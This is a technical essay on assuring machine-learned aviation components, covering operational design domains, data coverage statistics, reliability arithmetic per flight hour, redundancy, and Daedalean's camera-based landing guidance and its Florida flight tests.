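The operational design domain (ODD) defines what the data should cover, which developers need to know to judge whether the data have gaps. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* distinguishes the ODD, which applies to the learned component, from the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system. Developers derive the ODD from the operational domain and trace each ODD parameter back to it where they can.

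Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, worked through an example at the German Aerospace Center, DLR. Their system, PYCASX, warns pilots of possible collisions and uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. These are some of the entries in its operational domain:

| Attribute | Included or excluded | Value |
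|---|---|---|
| Altitude of both aircraft | Included | 10,000 to 66,000 feet |
| Horizontal airspeed of both aircraft | Included | 0 to 600 knots |
| Vertical rate of both aircraft | Included | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute |
| Vertical rate the pilot's own aircraft can achieve | Included | At least 2,000 feet per minute |
| Satellite positioning | Included | GPS |
| Adverse weather | Excluded | Any |
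| Buildings and other structures | Excluded | Any |

An excluded condition is one in which nobody may operate the system, or in which the crew or the aircraft must switch it off. For the learned component, Werner and colleagues add two columns. The first gives the expected distribution of each parameter, because a range alone does not show whether most encounters happen at 12,000 feet or at 35,000. The second lists the sensor that supplies the value.

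Developers also have to translate the parameters into the component's inputs. The part of PYCASX that gives vertical advice uses the height difference between two aircraft rather than their absolute altitudes. If each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute and the component looks ahead by, say, 40 seconds, differences of up to about 6,700 feet matter. For a camera, EASA expects extra parameters such as brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes. The component's ranges may be narrower than the system's, for example with stricter weather limits, or occasionally wider, when training on a broader range improves the model.

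A list of separate ranges can include combinations of values that are physically impossible. In the notation Werner and colleagues use, including a value means that the system works at that value in combination with every other included value. Read literally, the table therefore includes an aeroplane that is motionless at 66,000 feet. EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, so developers could raise the minimum airspeed with altitude. Such dependencies are easy to write when they follow from aerodynamics and much harder when they involve weather.

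An attribute missing from the table is more dangerous than a range that is too wide. Under the same notation, leaving an attribute out means assuming it has no effect on the system. Developers have to validate that assumption, and EASA asks experts in both the aircraft system and the learned component to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. In the lamp example, a team that never listed cabin temperature would have had no reason to measure lamps in the cold, and its data would still have passed every later check against the domain.

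### Complete data and representative data

EASA asks for data that are complete and representative. A complete data set covers the requirements and the whole operational design domain. A representative data set consists of independent samples from the right distribution, so each condition appears about as often as it should.

A set can easily have one property without the other. Suppose that 10% of an airline's landings take place at dawn, 70% in daylight, 10% at dusk and 10% at night, and that a team has 1,000 photographs, with 60, 800, 80 and 60 in those groups. The set is complete as far as time of day goes, because every group has examples. To check whether it is representative, the team can use a chi-square test, one of several that EASA mentions. It adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

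(60 − 100)²/100 + (800 − 700)²/700 + (80 − 100)²/100 + (60 − 100)²/100 ≈ 50

With four groups, chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only one time in twenty, so the set contains too much daylight. A set can also be representative but incomplete. A condition that occurs in one landing out of 10,000 will be missing from about 90% of representative sets of 1,000 landings. If developers add examples of that condition to make the set complete, they distort the set's frequencies and then have to weight the examples or report results for each condition separately.

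To check that a data set is complete, EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into bands, which cuts the domain into boxes, and counting the examples in each box. Another method, principal component analysis, reduces many parameters to two or three, which people can plot to look for clusters and empty areas. Both methods work better for tables of numbers than for pictures. A photograph has a measurable brightness, but nobody can list every background that might appear behind a runway. For such data, EASA describes a function that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that it belongs to the domain. Developers check that this probability is high for sets from inside the domain and low for sets from outside it.

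EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, partly to find out how well such methods work. In *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues drew on over 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. They tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on aviation data for transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions.

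The researchers dismissed few of the methods, but none could measure completeness or representativeness directly or isolate even some of the fifteen factors. The results remained "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis. The experiments gave useful information about tables and images but not about speech. Belkacem and colleagues recommend using the operational design domain to specify the data in advance, then using the trained model's errors to find what the data still lack. This is sensible, but the team will see errors only on examples it has already thought to collect. EASA therefore has a list of methods but no pass mark, and two competent experts could reach different verdicts on the same data.

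### Ten parameters in five bands

Counting examples in boxes sounds like a way out of this uncertainty, but the number of boxes grows very quickly. Ten parameters with five bands each produce

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

combinations. A recorder that saved one example per second, and by some miracle never visited the same box twice, would need 113 days to put a single example in each. With a hundred examples per box the total approaches a billion. Some combinations are physically impossible, and developers can strike those out, but ten parameters is also a modest number for a camera.

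Software testers have long faced the same problem, and one of their answers is pairwise coverage, which requires the tests to include every combination of bands for any two parameters, rather than for all ten. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of bands, so the tests must cover 1,125 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and known constructions need fewer than 50.

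Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests than trying every combination, but it leaves many combinations of three conditions untested. With ten parameters that each take five values, there are 120 ways to choose three parameters and 125 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 15,000 triples. Each test covers 120 of them, so fifty tests cover at most 6,000 and leave at least 60% untested. Glare on a runway is a plausible example of what such tests miss. It takes a wet surface, a low sun and an approach towards the sun, and a pairwise set could include every pair of these conditions without including all three together.

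Pairwise testing of conventional software relies on past experience that many faults depend on only one or two conditions. Engineers can also read the code to see which conditions interact. They can't do this with a neural network, because its first layer mixes all the inputs. A passed test also doesn't show that the network works throughout the tested combination of ranges, since even a single range of brightness includes many different levels.

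What rescues the situation to some extent is that networks can often interpolate, so not every box needs its own examples. Dietterich proposes measuring how far a model departs from a straight line between two neighbouring training examples, *x*₁ and *x*₂:

max over α of | *f*(α*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂) − [α*f*(*x*₁) + (1 − α)*f*(*x*₂)] |, with α between 0 and 1

If this number is small, the model does not behave strangely between the two points. Dietterich warns that the available methods of calculating it may not scale to large problems. The check also does not cover regions beyond the outermost examples, and it assumes that a straight line is roughly the right answer, which is reasonable for fuel consumption but less so for a decision to climb or descend.

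Developers cannot collect data evenly across all operating conditions, so they have to choose where to focus. Dietterich recommends dividing the domain into scenarios, analysing the hazards of each, and collecting data for all of them, with more effort where the risk is greater. This puts safety engineers in charge of data collection, whereas machine learning developers conventionally gather as much data as possible from wherever it is available.

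### Letting the data draw the boundary

Developers can also work in the opposite direction and derive the operating conditions from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded state as the top of a smooth hill, with a height of one at that state and a height near zero far away. Write αᵢ(*x*) for the height of hill *i* at a new state *x*. The hills combine into a single score:

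α(*x*) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

If two hills have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at some point, the score there is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some valid records and decide what share of valid states they are willing to exclude by mistake. Hills are wide where records are dense and narrow around isolated ones, so the method is conservative where data are thin. If developers know of states outside the domain, the algorithm shrinks the nearest hills until the score at each one of those states is low enough.

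The researchers compared the method with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. On an artificial banana-shaped domain, they measured the overlap between the true and derived domains as a share of their combined area. The method scored 0.78 and the hull 0.34. On a ring-shaped domain, the two scored almost the same, but the hull filled in the hole, while the method's errors lay close to the edges.

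The researchers tested the method on aviation data from simplified vertical and horizontal collision avoidance systems whose true domains they knew. The records contained 622,110 states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. The researchers generated a million test states and allowed the method to wrongly reject 10% of valid states. More than 99% of the states it accepted were valid, but it accepted only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The records did not cover large parts of the domain. In another test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical data. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points from that region. The method wrongly accepted 4%, and about 0.6% once it had examples of what to exclude.

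For a safety function, rejecting valid states is usually better than accepting invalid ones, though a system that reports being out of bounds half the time is not much use. The more serious limitation is that the method finds where aircraft have flown, not where the component is safe. If crews regularly fly hurried, unstable approaches, the domain will include them. The team also drew the test data from the same processes as the records, so the results do not show how the method handles distribution shift or wrong labels. The number of parameters is already a problem at five, because in a sparsely sampled artificial case the size of the derived domain at a fixed threshold depended heavily on one width setting. Christensen and colleagues present the result as one piece of evidence to use alongside expert judgement. The method may be more valuable for exposing gaps in a set of flight records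 than for defining the domain.

### Emergencies

Training data has its largest gaps in emergencies, where the stakes are highest. Flight records consist mostly of normal operations, which worried several specialists Hayes and Skogstad interviewed. One could not see how an AI system would support a pilot in an emergency when "it's never seen one itself". Another had noticed that some designers from other industries do not realise how much rare cases matter in aviation until a regulator raises the subject. Data preparation can make the shortage worse. EASA lists the removal of presumed outliers among the sources of error, and someone cleaning a data set may mistake a real engine failure for a broken sensor and delete the record.

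One interviewee argued that more data on emergencies would not help. The interviewee said that people learn the regular verbs of a language by rule and memorise the exceptions, whereas machine-learning systems "just generalize everything into rules".

Neural networks can memorize individual training cases without learning a general rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on tens of thousands of photographs with random labels. The networks learned to reproduce practically all of the labels. Since no rule could connect the pictures to the labels, the networks must have stored the individual cases. On new photographs they did no better than chance.

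Memorisation can even improve a model's accuracy on new data. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), measured memorisation by training many models with and without a given example. If models get an odd photograph right 90% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% when it is not, its memorisation score is 0.7. Many unusual photographs had high scores. Removing these from the training set reduced accuracy on new photographs more than removing the same number at random did, apparently because some of the new photographs resembled them.

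The interviewee's example of language models writing "went" and not "goed" also supports the opposite conclusion. Irregular verbs are among the most common words in any language, so "went" appears countless times in the models' training data, while a particular kind of engine failure may appear in the flight records once or never. If one example in 100,000 is an emergency and all have equal weight, getting it completely wrong adds almost nothing to the average error that training minimises. Techniques that stop a model from fitting noise also make it less likely to fit a single emergency, and the small networks that suit avionics have less capacity to learn exceptions. Giving rare cases more weight, the obvious remedy, does not reliably work. Belkacem and colleagues tried two ways of correcting unbalanced data for the drone collision avoidance model and found no clear improvement in how well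 it generalised.

A neural network can learn a rare case and may then handle others that closely resemble it, but engineers can't count on it to generalize from that case as a pilot would. Conventional software has an advantage because an engineer who foresees a double engine failure can write a requirement for it without any recorded examples, though neither technology helps much in emergencies that nobody foresaw.

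A further difficulty comes from the sensors rather than from learning. Another of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees observed that sensors miss much of what happens in an emergency. A crew may smell smoke or feel an unfamiliar vibration through the seat, and more recordings from the existing sensors would not let a network detect either.

### Simulated data and the gap to reality

Few airline pilots have had an engine fire in flight, but they prepare for one in a simulator. Developers can similarly train a network on artificial examples, either by altering real ones, for instance by rotating or cropping photographs, or by generating new ones from computer models. Alterations are easy to make, but they add only variations that the developer already expects to be harmless, and some are not, such as mirroring an image of a runway, which reverses its numbers. Simulation can produce conditions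 too dangerous to fly in, and it supplies exact labels because the program sets the position of each runway it draws.

EASA accepts synthetic data to fill gaps, but ideally wants developers to collect real-world data for the test set and add synthetic data where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. If a network imitates an existing calculation, as Collins's cruise-level function does, EASA allows every test example to come from a high-fidelity model.

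In other cases, engineers need to know how much the simulation differs from reality. The most direct way to measure this is to recreate real flights. Engineers feed the recorded position, weather and time of day into the simulator, run the frozen model on both the real and the simulated frames, and compare its errors. If the model misses 2% of the runways in the real frames and 0.5% in the simulated ones, the simulated frames are too easy, and simulator results for other conditions probably overstate the model's accuracy too.

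Engineers can also compare the data without the model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which EASA suggests for simple features such as brightness, looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max over *x* of | *F*_real(*x*) − *F*_sim(*x*) |

If 30% of the real photographs but only 12% of the simulated ones fall below a certain brightness, *D* is at least 0.18. To compare whole images, engineers can train a second network to tell real from simulated. If it does no better than chance on new images, it has found no difference. Better accuracy shows that the two sets differ, but the difference may be in something like cloud texture, which may not matter for finding a runway.

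All these comparisons need real data from the same conditions, and there are hardly any for emergencies. The gap between simulation and reality is therefore easiest to measure in routine conditions, where simulation is least needed. Engineers can check the simulator in nearby conditions that test pilots can fly safely, such as an approach with one engine at idle, and argue from physics that it stays accurate in slightly more extreme ones. This argument depends on developers having anticipated everything that happens in an emergency. If they forget the accompanying warnings, as Boeing did with MCAS, they will train a network on thousands of simulated emergencies that lack those warnings.

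## From model errors to failures per flight hour

Developers usually report a model's performance as the share of answers it gets right, such as 99.9% of test images. Safety targets instead limit the probability of a failure per flight hour, which must not exceed one in a billion for catastrophic failures. Even with perfect data, converting the first figure into the second requires knowing how often the model runs, whether its errors occur singly or in clusters, and which errors endanger the aircraft.

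### Ten answers a second

Because a frozen model is deterministic, it may seem odd to speak of its probability of failure. The randomness comes from outside. Weather, traffic and lighting determine which inputs arrive, and the model gets a certain share of them wrong. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reasoned this way about software of every kind. If a program fails with a constant probability *p* on each input and receives *K* inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

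1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − exp(−*Kpt*)

A camera system that makes ten inferences a second makes 36,000 an hour. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times better than 99.9% accuracy, it makes 3.6 errors an hour on average and has about a 3% chance of completing an hour without any. Working backwards, if every single error were catastrophic, the target of one in a billion would allow an error rate of

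10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per inference

or one error in 36 trillion images.

Neither figure is a real failure rate. The formula assumes that errors on different inferences are independent, but two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes two patterns of error across successive frames. In the first, the network gets one unusual frame wrong, and changing a single pixel might be enough to correct the error, so the next frame is no more likely than usual to go wrong. In the second, the aircraft has entered conditions that the training data covered thinly or that make the task harder, so after one error another is more likely.

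A network that averages 3.6 errors an hour might make them in isolated frames, which ordinary software can filter out by comparing each frame with its neighbours. With the same average, it might instead work flawlessly for ten hours and then miss the same aeroplane in 36 consecutive frames, leaving the pilot without help for 3.6 seconds. Standard filters assume that errors are uncorrelated over time, so Cima and colleagues want developers to check the average error separately in different parts of the operating domain.

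The formula also counts every error as a failure. If a camera system misses a distant aeroplane in one frame and finds it in the next, the pilot loses a tenth of a second. Correct answers can also matter little, because most frames of most flights contain no traffic. A network that never reported any aircraft could be correct on more than 99.9% of frames.

It is more useful to start from the occasions on which the aircraft depends on the function:

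failures per hour = (occasions per hour) × (probability that the function fails on an occasion) × (probability that nothing else prevents the harm)

Suppose an aeroplane meets conflicting traffic once in 100 hours, its camera system misses one such conflict in 1,000, and the pilot fails to see one in 100 of the conflicts the camera misses. These invented figures give one failure in 10 million hours. The pilot's miss rate is the hardest to estimate, because haze that hides traffic from the camera also hides it from the pilot.

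### Emergency braking, from the aircraft to the image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) makes this kind of conversion for an aircraft emergency-braking system. While the aircraft taxies, a network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew if they approach a restricted area. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning. The pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, so a failure to warn them counts as minor, with a target of no more than one per 1,000 flight hours.

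Pai divides this target among the parts of the system with a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can combine to cause a system failure. Pai allows the learned component to fail to confirm a sign on 4 flights in 10,000. An average flight passes two such signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi past a sign.

The next step gets from signs to images. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds that Pai allows for the pilot's reaction, and another 20 metres while it stops. If the network can first detect the sign from 85 metres away, it has the remaining 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which to find it. It examines 12 images in that time. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, in any order, and therefore fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network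 misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The largest *p* that meets the target is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 failures in 100,000 and leaves some margin. If *p* rose to 0.2, the system would fail about 4 times in 1,000, twenty times the target.

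A network that misses one image in ten can therefore support a target of 2 in 10,000, as long as its misses are independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, since the images form a continuous video. Pai considers the assumption harmless because engineers use it only to set the requirements, which meet the safety target "by construction", and must then verify the system on realistic, correlated images.

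The claim about construction is too strong. Suppose a network misses 9.9% of the images in ordinary encounters, but misses all 12 in one encounter out of 1,000, perhaps when a low sun shines on a dirty sign. Its average miss rate is still just under 10%, so it meets the requirement for single images, but it fails on about one sign in 1,000, five times the target. Engineers would discover this only by testing whole encounters against the original limit of 2 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the network meets that limit, they would need about 15,000 separate encounters without a failure, which is a lot of taxiing but not an unreasonable amount.

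The analysis also leaves out false alarms and other objects that the network could mistake for the sign, which Pai concedes makes the requirements too optimistic. The method is still useful because, according to Pai, EASA's guidance does not explain how to derive a model's required performance from a safety target. In this case, a developer can trace the requirement that the network find 90% of signs back to a failure of the aircraft.

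### What a test set can establish

Developers then have to show, with a limited number of test images, that the model achieves the required error rate. A common tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the error measured on *n* independent test images differs from the true error by more than a tolerance ε:

P( |true error − test error| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

If a network gets 10 of 10,000 images wrong, its test error is 0.1%. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05, which gives a tolerance of ε = √(ln 40 ÷ 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The true error could therefore be as high as 1.5%. At ten inferences a second, that would be more than 500 errors an hour, instead of the 36 expected from the test error. Halving the tolerance requires four times as many images. In the braking case, Pai chose a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points and 99.9% confidence,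 which requires 26,393 images.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary when errors are rare, because it allows for the widest possible spread in the results. If a model makes no errors on *n* images, an exact calculation puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To support an error rate of 1 in 10,000, developers would need 30,000 images with no model errors by this method and about 184 million by Hoeffding's.

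Both methods assume that developers draw the test images independently and from the same distribution as the images the model will process in operation. Frames from the same landing are not independent, so 10,000 frames from 20 landings are closer to 20 samples than to 10,000. Using a test set to choose between models can also make its results less reliable, because the best-scoring model may have done well on those images by chance. Cima and colleagues warn that such comparisons need careful control. If a team picks the best of 100 models this way, the tolerance in the example grows from 1.4% to 2.0%.

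When a function has only a few numerical inputs, engineers can check every point on a grid of inputs instead of a sample. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of collision-avoidance networks with the correct answer at every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. This guarantees correct outputs at the grid points, but not between them. The method is not feasible for networks that take photographs as input, because there are too many possible photographs to check.

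### Three billion hours

For the most serious failures, even an ideal test would take too long. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is exp(−λ*T*). Testers who want to claim a rate below λ need this chance to be no more than α, the risk of error they are willing to accept. The shortest sufficient test, if nothing fails, is

*T* = −ln(α) ÷ λ

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so demonstrating a target of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours.

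| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Duration with 100 systems running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in general, as did Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

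Repairing faults as they appear does not make a program reliable enough. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing a program can also introduce a new fault, as can retraining a model, and testers can rule that out only with another long run.

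Testers can run a network faster than it would run in flight. At ten inferences a second, 3 billion hours contain about 10¹⁴ inferences, and a computer that ran a small network a million times a second would finish them in three and a half years. But the inputs would have to come from 3 billion hours of varied flying, or from a simulator that correctly reproduces events that rare. Testers also need to know the right answer for each input, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than running the program.

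Makers of conventional software can't demonstrate such rates either, and regulators don't ask them to. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. The reason it gives, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, is that "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Developers rely instead on the assurance process and on keeping new designs simple and close to proven ones.

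Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence of this kind could justify extreme numbers. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous projects and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 92% after ten successes. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) was more hopeful, arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore worried that where measurement is possible, developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

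The testing limit therefore applies to both technologies, but it is a bigger problem for networks because reviewers cannot make up for it by reading the code. *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, by Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues at DLR, calls the assessment of failure rates for learned components an open question. For drones, it suggests combining numerical methods with operating restrictions, such as flying only by day.

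### When two models fail together

Engineers achieve very low failure rates in hardware by duplicating parts, and they could try the same with models. The pair fails when both models are wrong about the same input:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails when A has failed)

If two models, A and B, each fail in one case in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail in one case in a million. If B instead fails in a tenth of the cases where A does, both fail in one case in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

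Two models can share that many failures even if separate teams build them without communicating, because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of images contain glare, and that each model fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each model then fails on one image in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures on glare images are independent, both models fail on one glare image in 100, which is one image in 10,000 overall.

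John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on conventional software by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli's description of the experiment, the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. They failed together so much more often than expected by chance that Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

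The system's failure rate then depends on how often its programs fail together, which is very hard to measure. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second and vote, each failing on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Testers cannot measure the rate of shared failures at the level of reliability that large aircraft need, because they would have to wait for events that may occur once in a thousand years.

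Neural networks have additional reasons to fail together. Two networks trained on the same photographs learn from the same gaps and wrong labels, and if they use the same camera, a drop of water on the lens affects both. Giving the networks different numbers of layers does little to fix either problem. Pairing a camera with radar removes more of the common causes, although radar has its own weaknesses. Engineers also have to decide what happens when the two disagree. If either model alone can raise an alert, the pair misses less but gives more false alarms.

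### A statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying neural networks in any field by sampling. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must withstand. The developer then estimates the failure probability with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't need access to the network's parameters.

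RoMA starts with an image the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly disturbed copies, for example by adding noise. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong class. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin of error.

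Setting the limit before measuring is sensible, because no test can determine how many failures society should accept. The tools also seem to estimate ordinary probabilities well. On collision-avoidance networks small enough for an exact count, RoMA came within 1% of the true value in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Levy and Perl claim much more than this evidence supports. Their example is a certificate that a road vehicle's emergency braking fails once in a billion operating hours, and it contains no measured results. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, but a sample of a thousand disturbed copies reaches only about three. Beyond that, RoMA assumes that the scores still follow the curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores do not follow a bell curve, and that sampling can miss a narrow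 region of dangerous inputs.

They also write that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but do not carry out the calculation. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, the formula gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take 84,000 years.

Two further problems would remain even with unlimited computing. The method samples only images that the network classifies correctly, so it ignores pedestrians the network misses. A network that missed one pedestrian in 20 could receive an excellent certificate if small disturbances never affected the other 19. The example also compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per operating hour, and at ten images a second the two differ by a factor of 36,000.

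Levy and Perl present aviation as proof that engineers can verify numerical safety thresholds for complex systems, but that precedent covers hardware, not software. They also state that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, which is true only if the faulty requirements behind MCAS do not count as a software failure.

The tools are better suited to more modest claims. In Pai's braking case, the network may miss one image in ten. Developers could use the tools to estimate how often camera noise makes the network miss a sign it would otherwise detect, but they would have to measure separately how many signs it misses in clear images.

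## Learned vision for landing, taxiing and avoiding traffic

Pilots find runways and other aircraft mostly by looking out of the window. Software built on explicit rules does this badly, because canals and roads have long straight edges like a runway's, and haze can hide the edges of a real runway. A trained network handles such variation better but can still make mistakes. In a 2021 flight test, a network briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

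### What the older aids depend on

An instrument landing system (ILS) uses antennas beside the runway to transmit two radio beams, one along the centreline and one along the descent path. A receiver on board measures how far the aircraft has strayed from each. The receiver needs no view of the runway, so an ILS works at night and in fog. According to *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, by the Airbus subsidiary Acubed, some airliners can already land and slow to taxi speed without the pilot, but only on suitably equipped runways. The beams can also bend. In 2011, a Boeing 777 landing automatically at Munich ran off the runway after a departing aeroplane disturbed the centreline signal. Satellite navigation needs no antennas at the runway, but people can jam or imitate its signals.

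Systems that warn of collisions between aircraft mostly rely on transponders, radios that report an aircraft's identity and height when another station sends them a query. Newer systems also use ADS-B, in which each aircraft broadcasts its position. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) point out that this equipment is too large, too heavy or needs too much power for many small drones. It also gives no warning of a balloon, or of a drone that transmits nothing.

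A camera-based system needs none of this equipment, but it does need light, contrast, a clear line of sight and training data that resemble the scene. Its weaknesses therefore differ from those of the older aids. It still works when jamming disables satellite navigation, but it can fail in fog that does not affect an ILS.

### One approach, from image to guidance

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete landing system that Daedalean built for small aeroplanes. It guides the aircraft from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, in daylight and clear weather, with the sun at least five degrees above the horizon.

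A forward-facing camera takes six 12.3-megapixel pictures a second. The test version had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of five milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than what the pilots saw. When the sun is low, glare washes out part of the picture. Later processing cannot restore detail that the camera did not record.

**Detection.** One network draws a box around each runway it finds, and conventional software tracks the boxes from frame to frame. If the network misses the runway, the pilot gets no guidance. A false detection can be worse, because the system crops the area around the box and passes it to a second network, which developers trained only on pictures that contain runways. Given a picture of a river, the second network will still produce runway measurements unless a separate check rejects the picture.

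**Runway geometry.** Daedalean's second network estimates six numbers instead of locating the runway's four corners, because trees sometimes hide the corners and a small error in one corner can cause a large error in the aircraft's estimated height. Two of the numbers give the point in the image where the runway's sides would meet if extended, three are angles, and the last is the distance in the image from that point to the near end of the runway.

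**Position.** A conventional formula turns the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation. One camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further away, so the formula also needs the runway's true width, which comes from a database. In the simplest case,

distance = *f* × *W* / *w*

where *W* is the true width, *w* the width in pixels and *f* a constant of the camera. If an image 1,024 pixels wide covers 60 degrees, *f* is about 887 pixels. A 45-metre runway six kilometres away is then fewer than seven pixels wide, and an error of one pixel changes the calculated distance by about 900 metres. At 600 metres, the same error costs about nine metres. Daedalean's system uses more than the width, but its estimates also get worse with distance, because the sides of a distant runway look almost parallel.

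An error in the database's runway width, by contrast, makes the estimated distance and height wrong by about the same proportion. If a runway is 32 metres wide and the database gives 30, an aircraft two kilometres away and 105 metres up appears to be 1,875 metres away and 98 metres up. The descent angle hardly changes, so the aircraft can seem to be on the right path while both estimates are wrong.

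**Filtering.** Individual estimates jump around, so a Kalman filter compares each one with a prediction from the aircraft's earlier movement. In one dimension,

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), with *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction and *R* that of the measurement. Suppose the prediction is good to 5 metres and the measurement to 20. *K* is then about 0.06, and a measurement that is 40 metres off moves the estimate by only 2 metres. If the network wrongly reports that its measurement is also good to 5 metres, *K* rises to 0.5 and the estimate moves by 20 metres.

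This kind of overconfidence appeared on unfamiliar runways. Daedalean's networks estimate their own uncertainty, and about 68% of errors should fall within one reported standard deviation. Balduzzi and colleagues report errors from one stage of training in locating the vertical position of the point where the runway's sides meet. The median error was 1.6 pixels on real images used in training and 16.8 pixels on runways excluded from training. The share of errors within one standard deviation dropped from 73% to 23%. At a new airport, the network would therefore make larger errors while the filter gave the network's measurements too much weight.

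The guidance display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is left or right of the path and above or below it, much as an ILS does. The test display also drew the calculated runway edges over the camera picture. This outline is a good check on the networks, because if it fits the runway, the geometry is right. It does not reveal a wrong runway width in the database, because the outline would still fit.

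### The tests in Florida

EASA and Daedalean ran two projects on learning assurance, using the company's products as worked examples. The first project used its landing system, and the second, as Cima and colleagues explain, used a visual traffic detector. The FAA then worked with Daedalean on the landing system from September 2020 to September 2021, partly to learn whether it could back up satellite navigation during an outage.

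On 31 March 2021, an Avidyne pilot flew the system in a Cessna 182 on the Atlantic coast of Florida while FAA staff watched. The project's summary lists two flights and 18 approaches, but its appendix lists 20 approaches.

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | Day | Good guidance, with brief losses during deliberate sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | Day | Good guidance on two of four approaches and none on the other two |
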